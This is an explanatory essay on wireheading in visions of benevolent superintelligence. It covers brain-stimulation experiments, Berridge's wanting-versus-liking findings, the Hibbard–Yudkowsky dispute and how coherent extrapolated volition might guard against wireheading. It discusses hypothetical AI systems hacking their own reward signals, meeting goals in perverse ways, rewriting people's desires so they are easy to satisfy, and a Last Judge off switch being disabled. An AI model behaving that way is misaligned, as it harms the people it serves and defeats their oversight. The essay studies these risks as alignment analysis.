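# Safeguards against wireheading in visions of benevolent superintelligence

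## What wireheading means and which visions try to prevent it

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain or mind, without the events that normally cause it. For example, a current running through an electrode could give someone the delight they would normally feel when an old friend turns up at the door. The idea matters in discussions of superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. If people told such a machine to make everyone happy, the most efficient way to obey could be to put everyone into permanent artificial bliss.

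The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have described at length what a good future with superintelligence might contain instead of wireheading. Their work includes several safeguards against it, some deliberate and some incidental.

### Electrodes and levers

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner were passing small currents into the brains of rats at McGill University in Montreal. Researchers at Yale had found a region where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever it had just done, and Olds and Milner were trying to repeat that result, but some of their electrodes ended up in the wrong place. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was giving one rat quarter-second bursts from a hand-held button when he noticed that it kept going back to the spot where the last burst had come. *Positive reinforcement produced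 by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. When they let rats control the current with a lever, some pressed it more than 1,000 times an hour.

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes later experiments in which rats leapt hurdles to reach the lever, endured electric shocks to the feet, and kept pressing for 24 hours or more until they dropped from exhaustion. It also includes an unpublished story about a macaque that gripped the switch so hard that a mechanic on the air-force base had to rig a landing-gear motor to pull it away.

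Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, tried the same thing on people. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* recounts an experiment that his group published in 1963, in which a 35-year-old man could trigger electrodes implanted in eight of his brain structures. Heath's best-known subject was patient B-19, a 24-year-old whom he was trying to cure of depression and of being gay. B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended.

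The word comes from Larry Niven's 1969 science-fiction story "Death by Ecstasy". Niven's wireheads have an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and most of them die because they stop looking after themselves.

### Wanting without liking

Olds and Heath took this pressing as a sign of pleasure. Most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer do, and Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge explain why in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. A lever press measures how hard an animal will work for something. To measure enjoyment separately, the researchers filmed animals' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones.

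The classic electrodes raise dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers long assumed to produce pleasure. If it did, animals without dopamine should enjoy sugar less. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall testing this on rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats never ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord, yet they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Consistent with this, mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards sweets but, if anything, licked their lips less than other mice.

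Berridge therefore separates "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the enjoyment of it. Wanting can occur without any liking. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used laser light to switch on certain neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a rod that gave electric shocks. Untreated rats touched the rod a few times and then kept away. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks per session and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the researchers turned the laser off, contacts fell to less than a quarter of their earlier level. The attraction returned when they turned the laser back on the next day.

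It is harder to say whether B-19 was happy. Heath reported that stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, but Kringelbach and Berridge write that they have never read of a patient who called these electrodes expressly pleasurable. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath noticed that B-19 used none of the delighted words he had expected, and wondered whether the man was simply bad at expressing his feelings. One patient, treated by a psychiatrist who was trying to change his sexuality, can't settle the matter. The animal experiments are stronger evidence, and they point to craving rather than pleasure.

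Wireheading that produces real pleasure may still be possible. Kringelbach and Berridge found small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain where the right chemicals make a rat like sweetness more, and stimulation of one amputee's brain stem, meant to relieve pain, brought on deep feelings of pleasure. Intense euphoria seems to require activating the whole pleasure circuit at once, which a superintelligence could presumably manage. But given this research, a creature's repeated requests for stimulation don't show that it is enjoying it, though people tend to assume they do. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cautions that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and departs from it mostly when something artificial interferes with dopamine, as wireheading easily can.

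### The machine's own reward

AI researchers often use the word for something else. Many AI systems learn from a reward signal, a number that rises when they do what their designers want. A capable enough system might take control of the signal and raise it as far as possible. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm also call this wireheading, but set it aside in a footnote. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses a related problem, in which an agent alters its own observations so that the world appears to be as its goal requires. Its remedy is to define the goal by the state of objects in the agent's learned model of the world.

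Preventing a machine from wireheading itself does not protect the people it serves. A machine could keep its own goals intact, measure pleasure accurately in real human brains, and then put an electrode into every brain because that scores best. Wireheading people is a separate danger, and the one that any vision of a benevolent superintelligence has to address.

### Blissful people, or nobody at all

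A long dispute between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard shows why a further distinction is needed. In 2001 Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build that learned recognition into more powerful machines as their values.

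Yudkowsky thought the plan would end in disaster. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky objected that a bliss drug, "euphoride", would satisfy the criterion, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a later book chapter, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine was supposed to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In his first message to Yudkowsky about the chapter (2006), he also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old version of his proposal. Since 2004, Hibbard had wanted the machine to keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by human agreement.

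Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the failure comes from how the machine learns, not from stupidity. A machine learns its concept of a smile from the examples it meets while it is weak. Nobody corrects it about molecular smileys then, because it can't make any yet. Many concepts fit those examples, so the examples alone can't determine which one the programmers meant. Once the machine can fill a galaxy with smileys, their vast number far outweighs the frowns of a few programmers.

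The central question is whether a machine that understands what people meant will therefore act on it. Hibbard argues persuasively in the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that machines could gain this understanding. Humans learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, and far more intelligent machines should be able to do the same. Yudkowsky can accept this and still worry that the machine's goal was fixed earlier, by a cruder process. The machine could then know that its makers are horrified without having any reason to stop.

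Hibbard had set several conditions for his machine. It would recognise humans as accurately as any human does. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, which removes the motive to kill the miserable, and it would average happiness across people, which removes the motive to create more of them. These conditions rule out the galaxy of mannequins. But in the same week, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised a different objection, that the machine would just find everyone's pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

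Hibbard answered that the machine should aim at "long-term life satisfaction", which people recognise in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy good conversation. This is a better reply than Powell allowed, since a wireheaded person would not fit that description. But a machine with that target pursues a list of good things, of which the feeling of happiness is only one. Hibbard also wanted the machine to update its standard as humans changed, so if the machine changed people, the changed people would set the new standard.

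In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the general problem "perverse instantiation", in which a machine meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its makers never intended. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) repeats his examples. A machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into constant smiles, and one with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. (Given what Berridge found, electrodes in the traditional places might produce only craving, but a superintelligence could look for better places.) Aliman and Kester think a measure of wellbeing that includes relationships, meaning and achievement would exclude the electrodes but would not be enough, because a machine might still make "all people flourish" by secretly killing most of them until the few who remained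 were all flourishing.

People still exist in Bostrom's examples, though wired or paralysed, whereas Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces contains no people or feelings. Hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else, falls somewhere between, with enormous pleasure but nobody whom a human would recognise as a person. Muehlhauser and Helm show how much depends on the wording of the goal. If a machine's designers define pleasure as what the hotspots in a human brain add to a sensation, the machine might rebuild human brains to get maximum pleasure from lying motionless on the ground. If they define it as any reward signal in any mind, the machine has a reason to build trillions of tiny minds, each running its signal up to the highest number it can. Restricting the goal to humans removes the reason to make hedonium, but not the reason to wire human brains for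 pleasure.

### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes building a superintelligence to act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant the proposal, usually shortened to CEV, to be built, but it is far from a detailed plan. He called some of its central quantities ad hoc and joked that the essay would be out of date within weeks. He also warned that choosing something nice for the machine to do was easier than making sure that a chosen goal didn't wipe out humanity. One of his examples of the harder problem was a machine trained to make humans smile.

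The Fun Theory essays, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 and 2009, ask what would make life worth living once the ordinary problems are solved. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the community site that hosts the essays, quotes his reason for writing them. George Orwell and others had noticed that authors can't seem to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live, and Yudkowsky feared that people would not work towards a future they couldn't imagine wanting. The essays are a guide to imagining good futures, and no one could program a machine with them as they stand. The LessWrong page mentions wireheading as an example of the common mistake of maximising only one human value.

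Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. Human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and human nature has become malleable. Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be then. The book is a philosophical inquiry and gives no instructions for a machine. It treats wireheading more as something people could choose to do than as an accident.

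Readers have to infer the safeguards in these writings from rules about whose wishes count, remarks on boredom and arguments about what pleasure leaves out, because none of the writings has a clause specifically prohibiting wireheading.

Whether wireheading is a failure depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering, so a strict hedonist has little reason to object to a wire that delivers real and lasting pleasure to everyone. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

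### Three ways onto the wire

Suppose a woman sings in an amateur choir on Thursday evenings. She enjoys most rehearsals, dreads the sight-reading and would not miss the Christmas concert.

Imposed wireheading, the kind in Bostrom's example, is when a superintelligence stimulates a person's pleasure circuits without her consent. It might switch on a woman's pleasure circuits while she sleeps and never switch them off. She would never go to choir again, and she would have refused if the machine had asked her the day before. A rule that required her consent would prevent this.

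Now suppose the machine only tells her that bliss is available. After a bad rehearsal she tries it for an evening, then asks to stay. A consent rule permits wireheading that she chooses. Preventing it would require overruling her or shaping her circumstances so that she never asked. Her request is also hard to interpret. B-19 protested too when his session ended, and Heath may have learned from this that he craved the stimulation but not whether he enjoyed it.

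In altered-want wireheading, the machine first changes what she wants. Over a year, it adjusts her mind until singing bores her and lying motionless appeals to her. Then it asks what she would like, and she sincerely asks for bliss. She has consented, and nobody has overruled her. The result would count as a success under a desire theory that considers only the desires she has by then.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a machine with the goal of satisfying human desires would have good reasons to prefer this last case. People's desires are inconsistent, and one person's can conflict with another's, as when two sopranos want the same solo. The machine could remove both problems by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. The philosopher David Chalmers had warned in 2010 against a machine that fulfils human values by changing them.

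There is no sharp line between choosing bliss and being changed into someone who wants it. The rats in Nguyen and Berridge's experiment sought out the shock rod because the laser made them want it, and a first evening of stimulation could create the singer's wish for a second. A safeguard meant to respect her wishes therefore also has to specify which wishes count: those she had on the Wednesday before, those she has once the stimulation has begun, or those she would have if she understood the stimulation better than she ever will.

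## Acting on idealized wishes: how coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky explains the idea behind CEV with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's "decision" and says that his "volition" is for box B.

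Under CEV, a superintelligence would act on people's volitions, even where these differ from their decisions. Someone who asks for endless pleasure may, like Fred, be asking for something other than what they want.

Yudkowsky lists four ways to describe what is wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had picked the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond, and A was only his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. All four descriptions favour box B, but the first two don't apply to wireheading, because a woman whose pleasure circuits are permanently on is not disappointed and never looks back with regret. Anyone who objects on her behalf has to appeal to what she was really after when she asked, or to what she would have chosen had she known more. Yudkowsky often writes of things that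 people's future selves will predictably regret. That wording protects her only if that future self has thought about the wire and is not connected to it.

To find a person's volition, the machine would combine what it knows about her, perhaps a complete readout of her brain, with what it knows about the world, and work out what she would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky labels the step from this knowledge to an answer "something complicated", and his essay gives no algorithm. When a reader asked how this would work, he said the machine should approximate the result of putting new knowledge into a mind, having it think for a year, and seeing what its opinions are after fifty years of growing up. The machine would predict the outcome without doing any of this to anyone. It would also have to avoid simulating people in so much detail that the simulations became people, which might limit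 its accuracy.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to track how far such a prediction can be trusted, two of which are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing the machine can find out will remove the uncertainty, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would not want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

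Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to a person as they are now. Fred's volition for box B is at short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. A volition at medium distance would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. He would find a volition at long distance completely incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks humans who help each other should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He lets a superintelligence go further, which matters a great deal for pleasure. Refusing someone bliss because she would change her mind after an afternoon's conversation is close to what a good friend does, but it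 is much harder to describe it as help if the bliss is refused, or forced on her, for the sake of a self she could never understand.

### "Just make me happy forever"

Suppose the choir singer gets home at midnight after a long shift and a bad rehearsal, and tells the machine, "Just make me happy forever." A wire that permanently stimulated pleasure in the singer's brain would fulfil the request. Yudkowsky defines CEV in eight clauses, which he presents as poetry and then explains one at a time. He doesn't apply them to a wish for pleasure, but they are specific enough to apply to this one.

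The machine would first consider what she would want if she knew more. She may not realise that an electrode in the usual places could leave her craving without enjoyment, or that she would never sing again. If her request depends on either mistake, she would no longer want the electrode once the mistake was corrected. But if the pleasure were real and lasting, she might know everything about it and still want it.

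Next, the machine would consider what she would want if she thought faster. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The singer is exhausted, and her request is her first idea. With a week to think, she might realize that she needs sleep and a shorter working day. This clause probably helps her the most, and it takes her only a short distance from her present wishes, since she would very likely agree over breakfast. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking smarter as well as faster, even with additional neurons, which increases that distance.

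The clause about being more the person she wished she were concerns her ideals for herself, which are discussed more fully below. The next clause is about growing up farther together. Yudkowsky does not want the machine to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, so it would model the singer among other people, arguing with them and changing her mind. Her friends might talk her out of the wire, or they might all become hedonists over the years and talk her into it. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolation leave out some social influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. A sales campaign for the wire looks similar, though his definition doesn't specify whether to leave it out.

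Suppose the singer takes the wire in half of the predictions and refuses it in the rest, so her volition has a lot of spread. Yudkowsky wants the machine to act where extrapolations converge, and elsewhere to keep options open and wait for people to decide. This is a stronger objection to the "forever" in her request than to the happiness. An evening of bliss leaves her other options open, as long as it doesn't create a craving, while a permanent wire removes nearly all of them.

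The remaining clauses are more abstract. Wishes should cohere, which depends on how the singer's volition combines with everyone else's. The extrapolation should proceed as people wish, so the machine would ask whether the singer wants this particular desire to count at all before working out what her volition favours. The machine should also interpret the result as people wish, and Yudkowsky uses this clause to cover the procedure's power to rewrite or replace itself. If extrapolated people preferred another procedure, the clauses that might have protected the singer from her midnight request could disappear.

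So the definition gives good grounds for refusing a request she makes when tired and ill-informed, but it doesn't settle whether to grant one she makes when rested and well-informed, because that depends on facts about her mind that Yudkowsky deliberately leaves for the machine to find. He discouraged people from guessing by requiring members of the SL4 mailing list to give money to his institute if they wanted to argue about what CEV would produce. They could pay $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

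### Wants that people don't want to have

Addicts often know the facts about their drug and have had years to think about it, so knowing more and thinking faster may not change what they ask for. Protection against wishes like theirs depends mostly on the clause about being more the people we wished we were, which concerns second-order wants (wants about one's own wants).

Yudkowsky returns to Fred, who has now decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but the machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. When the machine extrapolates Fred, his hope of being free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial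 beings are a myth. When it then reduces the hatred in its model, the resulting Fred is horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, at medium distance, does not include killing Steve. He suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would find such a discovery no stranger than learning which box holds the diamond.

The same procedure would work for a craving. If the singer had spent one evening receiving brain stimulation and was begging for more, the machine would reduce the craving in its model of her and check whether she would still ask. If the stimulation had produced what Berridge calls wanting without liking, the request should disappear. That result would also match her ideals if she had never wished to be someone who lives for stimulation.

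This approach is vulnerable because the result depends on which parts of her are weakened. She refuses the wire without her craving, but might accept it without her attachment to the choir. Yudkowsky answers that her own ideals determine which parts to strengthen and which to weaken. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of the moral theory, makes self-control one of the directions of extrapolation but acknowledges that it is unclear which parts of the self ought to control which others.

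People's ideals can also be mistaken. A gay man in 1963, told all his life that his attraction to men was an illness, might sincerely have wished to be rid of it. Fred's case offers a partial answer, because the machine counts his hope of being free of hatred only after checking that he would still have that hope if he stopped believing the myth that came with it. The gay man might well have given up his wish if he had learned that he had never been ill.

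A convinced hedonist is a harder case. If she wants bliss, wants to want it, and keeps both wants no matter how much she learns, her second-order wants give the machine no reason to refuse her.

### Wants that the machine has changed

Second-order wants are less help if a machine has already altered the person, since it could change her ideals along with her desires. In a June 2004 message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky raised the danger of a machine that satisfies desires by rewriting them, which Muehlhauser and Helm later described. He wrote that it would "wirehead on altering humans to have easily satisfied utility functions". A utility function is the numerical scale on which a perfectly consistent person would rank outcomes.

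Yudkowsky's remedy was for the machine to regard its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than treat human wishes as an external target. A machine that aims to satisfy people gains by lowering their standards, but one that aims to do what they would decide gains nothing by changing them, unless they would have decided on the change themselves.

The moral theory on Arbital contains a similar protection. On this theory, if you are considering a pill that would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds, taking it would not make the murders right. What is right depends on the extrapolated volition of the person judging at that moment, and the pill creates someone who wants something else. The theory also excludes arguments that hack the brain, such as a rotating spiral pattern that changes people's minds without giving them a reason.

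This is a strong answer to altered-want wireheading, as long as the machine keeps working from the singer as she was before it influenced her. But the 2004 essay also lets humanity's volition change as people grow up and make more decisions, and eventually lets their direct votes take over. A machine that followed it would have to distinguish growth, such as learning facts, weighing arguments and understanding oneself better, from tampering. That distinction would be very hard to apply to a year of small adjustments in which the singer, changed by each one, accepts the next.

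### Why everyone's wishes, and not each person's

In CEV, the singer's volition is one of billions, and the machine looks for what they agree on. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than the news suggests. He argued that hatreds point in different directions and cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up, like the photons in a laser. Better information and clearer thinking would remove other disagreements. If humanity's wishes turned out not to be coherent, the machine should report that rather than force an answer.

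In a collective extrapolation, the machine would work out what humanity would want it to do, rather than what the singer would want for herself. Humanity might want it to let everyone choose whether to use the wire, to forbid permanent wires, or to put everybody on one.

Yudkowsky thought that having the machine give each person her own extrapolated wish might be a good arrangement to end up with but a bad one to start from. People who began with a collective procedure could vote to replace it with an individual one, but the reverse would be impossible. Under an individual procedure, people would have no way to redesign the rules about how individuals interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever.

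The programmers would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky's main example is infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it will become an adult human; that idea comes from its genes and its parents. A machine that extrapolated only the infant's wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant. The example also bears on wireheading, because a baby mostly wishes for comfort, and a machine that took those wishes literally might never give it a reason to grow up.

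One reader, Christian Rovner, objected to a procedure that could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asked whether he wanted a minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him, and Rovner replied that he wanted people to have power over themselves. Yudkowsky granted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. He kept the collective design out of caution, because it can correct itself in more directions.

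His argument about reversibility is sound as far as it goes, but a collective procedure gives the singer less protection than an individual one, under which nobody else's taste for bliss could cause her to be wireheaded. A sufficiently strong and coherent collective wish for universal bliss could do so if the essay's separate restraints on the machine failed to stop it. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar danger. He wrote that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and nothing in his procedure rules this out.

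### What Yudkowsky withdrew and what he kept

The essay includes a partial retraction, because Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days. He had noticed that he was describing two things at once. One was an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants, which might then replace itself. The other was a "Nice Place to Live", a world that CEV would go on running. He had suggested, for example, that such a world should have a small set of background rules that anyone could learn. These rules might make the world pleasant, but he now thought they had no place in the starting procedure because they are guesses, add complexity, and are hard to remove later.

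A ban on wireheading would be a rule of this kind. By his reasoning, the programmers should leave it out and let extrapolated humanity decide whether to add it.

He also warned that he might scrap CEV in 2005. An older LessWrong wiki entry stated that he had considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, but the current entry no longer includes that claim. The essay suggests that he withdrew only the confusion between a procedure and a place, and kept the question of what people would want if they knew more.

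Yudkowsky restated the proposal years later in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. A superintelligence would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or ability to modify themselves. It would act only where most people, so extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing. For example, it might save humanity from a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

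The conditions no longer include growing up together, and self-knowledge and self-control have replaced the wish to be a better person. Self-control helps the singer resist a craving, but she loses the friends who might have persuaded her against it.

In the restatement, Yudkowsky also considers a machine that just predicts what civilisation will think in a thousand years and acts on that. One of his objections is that by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains, which would make their approval worthless as a guide. CEV therefore needs criteria for which changes of mind are improvements, and the restatement uses the familiar ones: new facts, more arguments and better self-understanding.

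Pleasure still has a limited role in coherent extrapolated volition. It can settle a choice that people's preferences leave open, but it doesn't entitle a helper to override a preference they hold firmly. Some people prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, so none of the three is their favorite. Yudkowsky suggests that a helper might measure how much they would enjoy each slice and serve the one they would like most. But he doesn't think that serving pepperoni to vegetarians because it would taste best to them counts as helping.

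Yudkowsky still regards CEV as the right goal for a superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give a machine complicated goals. Arbital describes it as a goal for a project's second AI, while the first should carry out a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he aimed for much less than an exact match with human values, and wrote that existing techniques were not on course even to stop a powerful AI from killing everyone.

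In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page about how a machine might combine conflicting wishes. Under one proposal, from Bostrom, people's representatives bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a flaw. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the lottery offers a 99 per cent chance of +1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, which averages slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent the entire future in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery as a starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

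## Limits on what extrapolated wishes may do

Suppose a superintelligence extrapolates people's wishes and finds that most people, if they were better informed and had longer to think, would want everyone's pleasure circuits switched on permanently. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains several restraints on what the machine could then do, although he wrote them with other dangers in mind and withdrew some of them before finishing the essay.

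### Listening for "no"

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" It needs fairly little agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, but a great deal to push humanity into one. A warning may come from future selves very unlike anyone alive today, whereas the case for pushing weakens quickly as the extrapolation becomes more distant or less certain.

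He considers a case in which there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks that would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Even if there is an 80 per cent chance that a person's distant extrapolated selves would value pleasure above everything else, the superintelligence may not wirehead her or spend a year nudging her towards wanting it. It does have a reason to protect the pleasures she already has, for instance from someone who plans to put a drug in the water that dulls all enjoyment.

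An advocate of bliss shouldn't be able to get around the limit by rephrasing the command as a veto, such as "Don't leave anyone without bliss," because the test is how narrow the resulting future is. A future in which everyone lies in bliss is very narrow, and forbidding all the others amounts to steering humanity into it.

The rule is weaker when the wish for bliss is close to what people already want. If nearly everyone would firmly agree to universal bliss after a week's thought, that agreement might meet the high standard for a yes. The rule also does little to stop the singer from choosing to wirehead herself. A future self who would regret that choice could veto it, but if the extrapolation favours bliss, her future selves may not object.

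Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought this caution resembled his own plan to give unhappiness more weight than happiness. But a wireheaded person shows no unhappiness for a machine to weigh, whereas a veto can count the objections she would have made if she were not wireheaded. Hibbard also challenged Yudkowsky's promise that "if we scream, the rules change", and that they change now if we would predictably scream later. He asked how this machine would recognise human emotions when Yudkowsky had ridiculed other machines for failing to. This objection takes "scream" too literally, since the machine would predict people's judgements.

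### First aid and laws of nature

Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. A machine that maximises happiness has no reason to stop short of stimulating people's brains with electrodes. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to satisfice, giving civilisation "emergency first aid" and time to grow up, while letting them decide their own future. Rough predictions might be enough for this. For example, the machine might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some measure. He expected the most agreement where the need was most obvious.

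Permanent bliss for healthy people is hardly first aid. But satisficing doesn't rule out wireheading, because an electrode that makes a miserable man content is good enough by any standard that measures only contentment, and it may be easier than repairing his life. Yudkowsky's wish for solutions that would be acceptable across the whole range of things extrapolated people might want offers better protection. Wireheading fails that test if many of those people would detest it. If the extrapolation showed a strong preference for bliss, wireheading could pass, and people might even want the machine to maximise rather than satisfice.

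The machine might maintain the few simple background rules that Yudkowsky had suggested for a pleasant world, instead of optimising every detail of people's lives. He meant rules that work like laws of nature. One such rule today, which he would like to change, is that people age, weaken and die. People should be able to use the rules to predict and manipulate their world.

A machine that only maintains such rules does not manage the singer's mood after a bad rehearsal, so it has no reason to look for a shortcut to her happiness. (Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays later argue for stable rules at more length.) But "everyone is always blissful" is also a short rule that anyone could learn. The requirement that people can manipulate their world protects better, since someone lying motionless in bliss manipulates nothing.

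### An off switch but no steering wheel

The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to review the predicted outcome before the machine acts. The judge answers 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop, and can't ask for changes. Yudkowsky applied the same principle to the programmers: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may abandon the project at any point before the final launch, but they may not keep adjusting a running CEV to get a result they like.

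With enough refusals, the programmers could steer the future by trying new definitions until one gave the outcome they preferred. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries. Choosing among three options gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he thought anyone who needed more tries was incompetent.

Arbital explains why the channel is so narrow by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a CEV. If they had looked at the result, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overridden it. But virtuously refusing to look might have let an unforeseen fault turn their world into paperclips. A judge who can give only a one-bit answer is a compromise between these two risks. Arbital even suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about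 the future they have lost.

A Last Judge could stop wireheading whether it is imposed on people, chosen by them, or chosen after their wants have been altered, because the judge can reject an outcome even if people consented to it. But the judge's off switch could malfunction, as *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* points out, or reckless people could remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch, they suspected a fault, and a rival team was about to release something worse.

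The same post considers a judge who is also an extrapolated person. If the judge's extrapolation rests on the same mistaken assumption as the one being judged, the judge may approve the mistake. For example, a faulty procedure that turned everyone into a hedonist could turn the judge into one too. A judge who has not been extrapolated avoids this problem but has only ordinary human wisdom.

### What a majority could discard

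When Yudkowsky separated the starting procedure from the pleasant world it might lead to, he moved the background rules, including the asymmetry between yes and no, out of the starting procedure. He worried about inertia. If people must compromise even over how to change the rules, they can almost never get rid of the need to compromise, so he wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely.

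Yudkowsky left room for the asymmetry to return if it didn't clog the system, and elsewhere in the essay he still wants the procedure to respect vetoes from distant selves. But an extrapolated majority could discard the asymmetry, along with the background rules and satisficing. Of these restraints, only the Last Judge doesn't depend on the majority, and he wasn't sure the final design would include one.

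In his example, a selfish 80 per cent might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. They might also let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, because allowing this would not harm the 80 per cent themselves. They might even make sure that the 20 per cent grew up selfish too.

Suppose the 80 per cent favour universal bliss and the singer is among the 20 per cent who don't. Selfish hedonists want bliss for themselves and gain little by wiring her, unless they want the resources she uses. Benevolent hedonists are more dangerous to her because they want bliss for her own good. They could vote to impose the wire on her or to have the 20 per cent grow up wanting it. The second option would be altered-want wireheading.

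Under the original rules, her side would have a chance, because a strong, settled refusal by 20 per cent could defeat a mild or muddled preference among 80 per cent, though perhaps not a passionate one. If the majority dropped those rules, even a mild preference could be enough. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes an AI that always chooses whichever option would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If a solid 51 per cent think it would be sort of nice to hurt everyone else, the AI hurts the other 49 per cent as much as possible. A majority that barely cared would not normally risk a civil war over this, but a superintelligence removes that risk.

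The post argues that each person needs meaningful influence over the AI's aims for her, and that no AI designed to do what a group wants can provide this. It also rejects the apparently easy fix of allowing only actions that leave nobody worse off, because among billions of people every possible action, including doing nothing, leaves someone worse off. Such influence over the AI's aims would protect the singer from the 80 per cent, but not from her own request for a wire.

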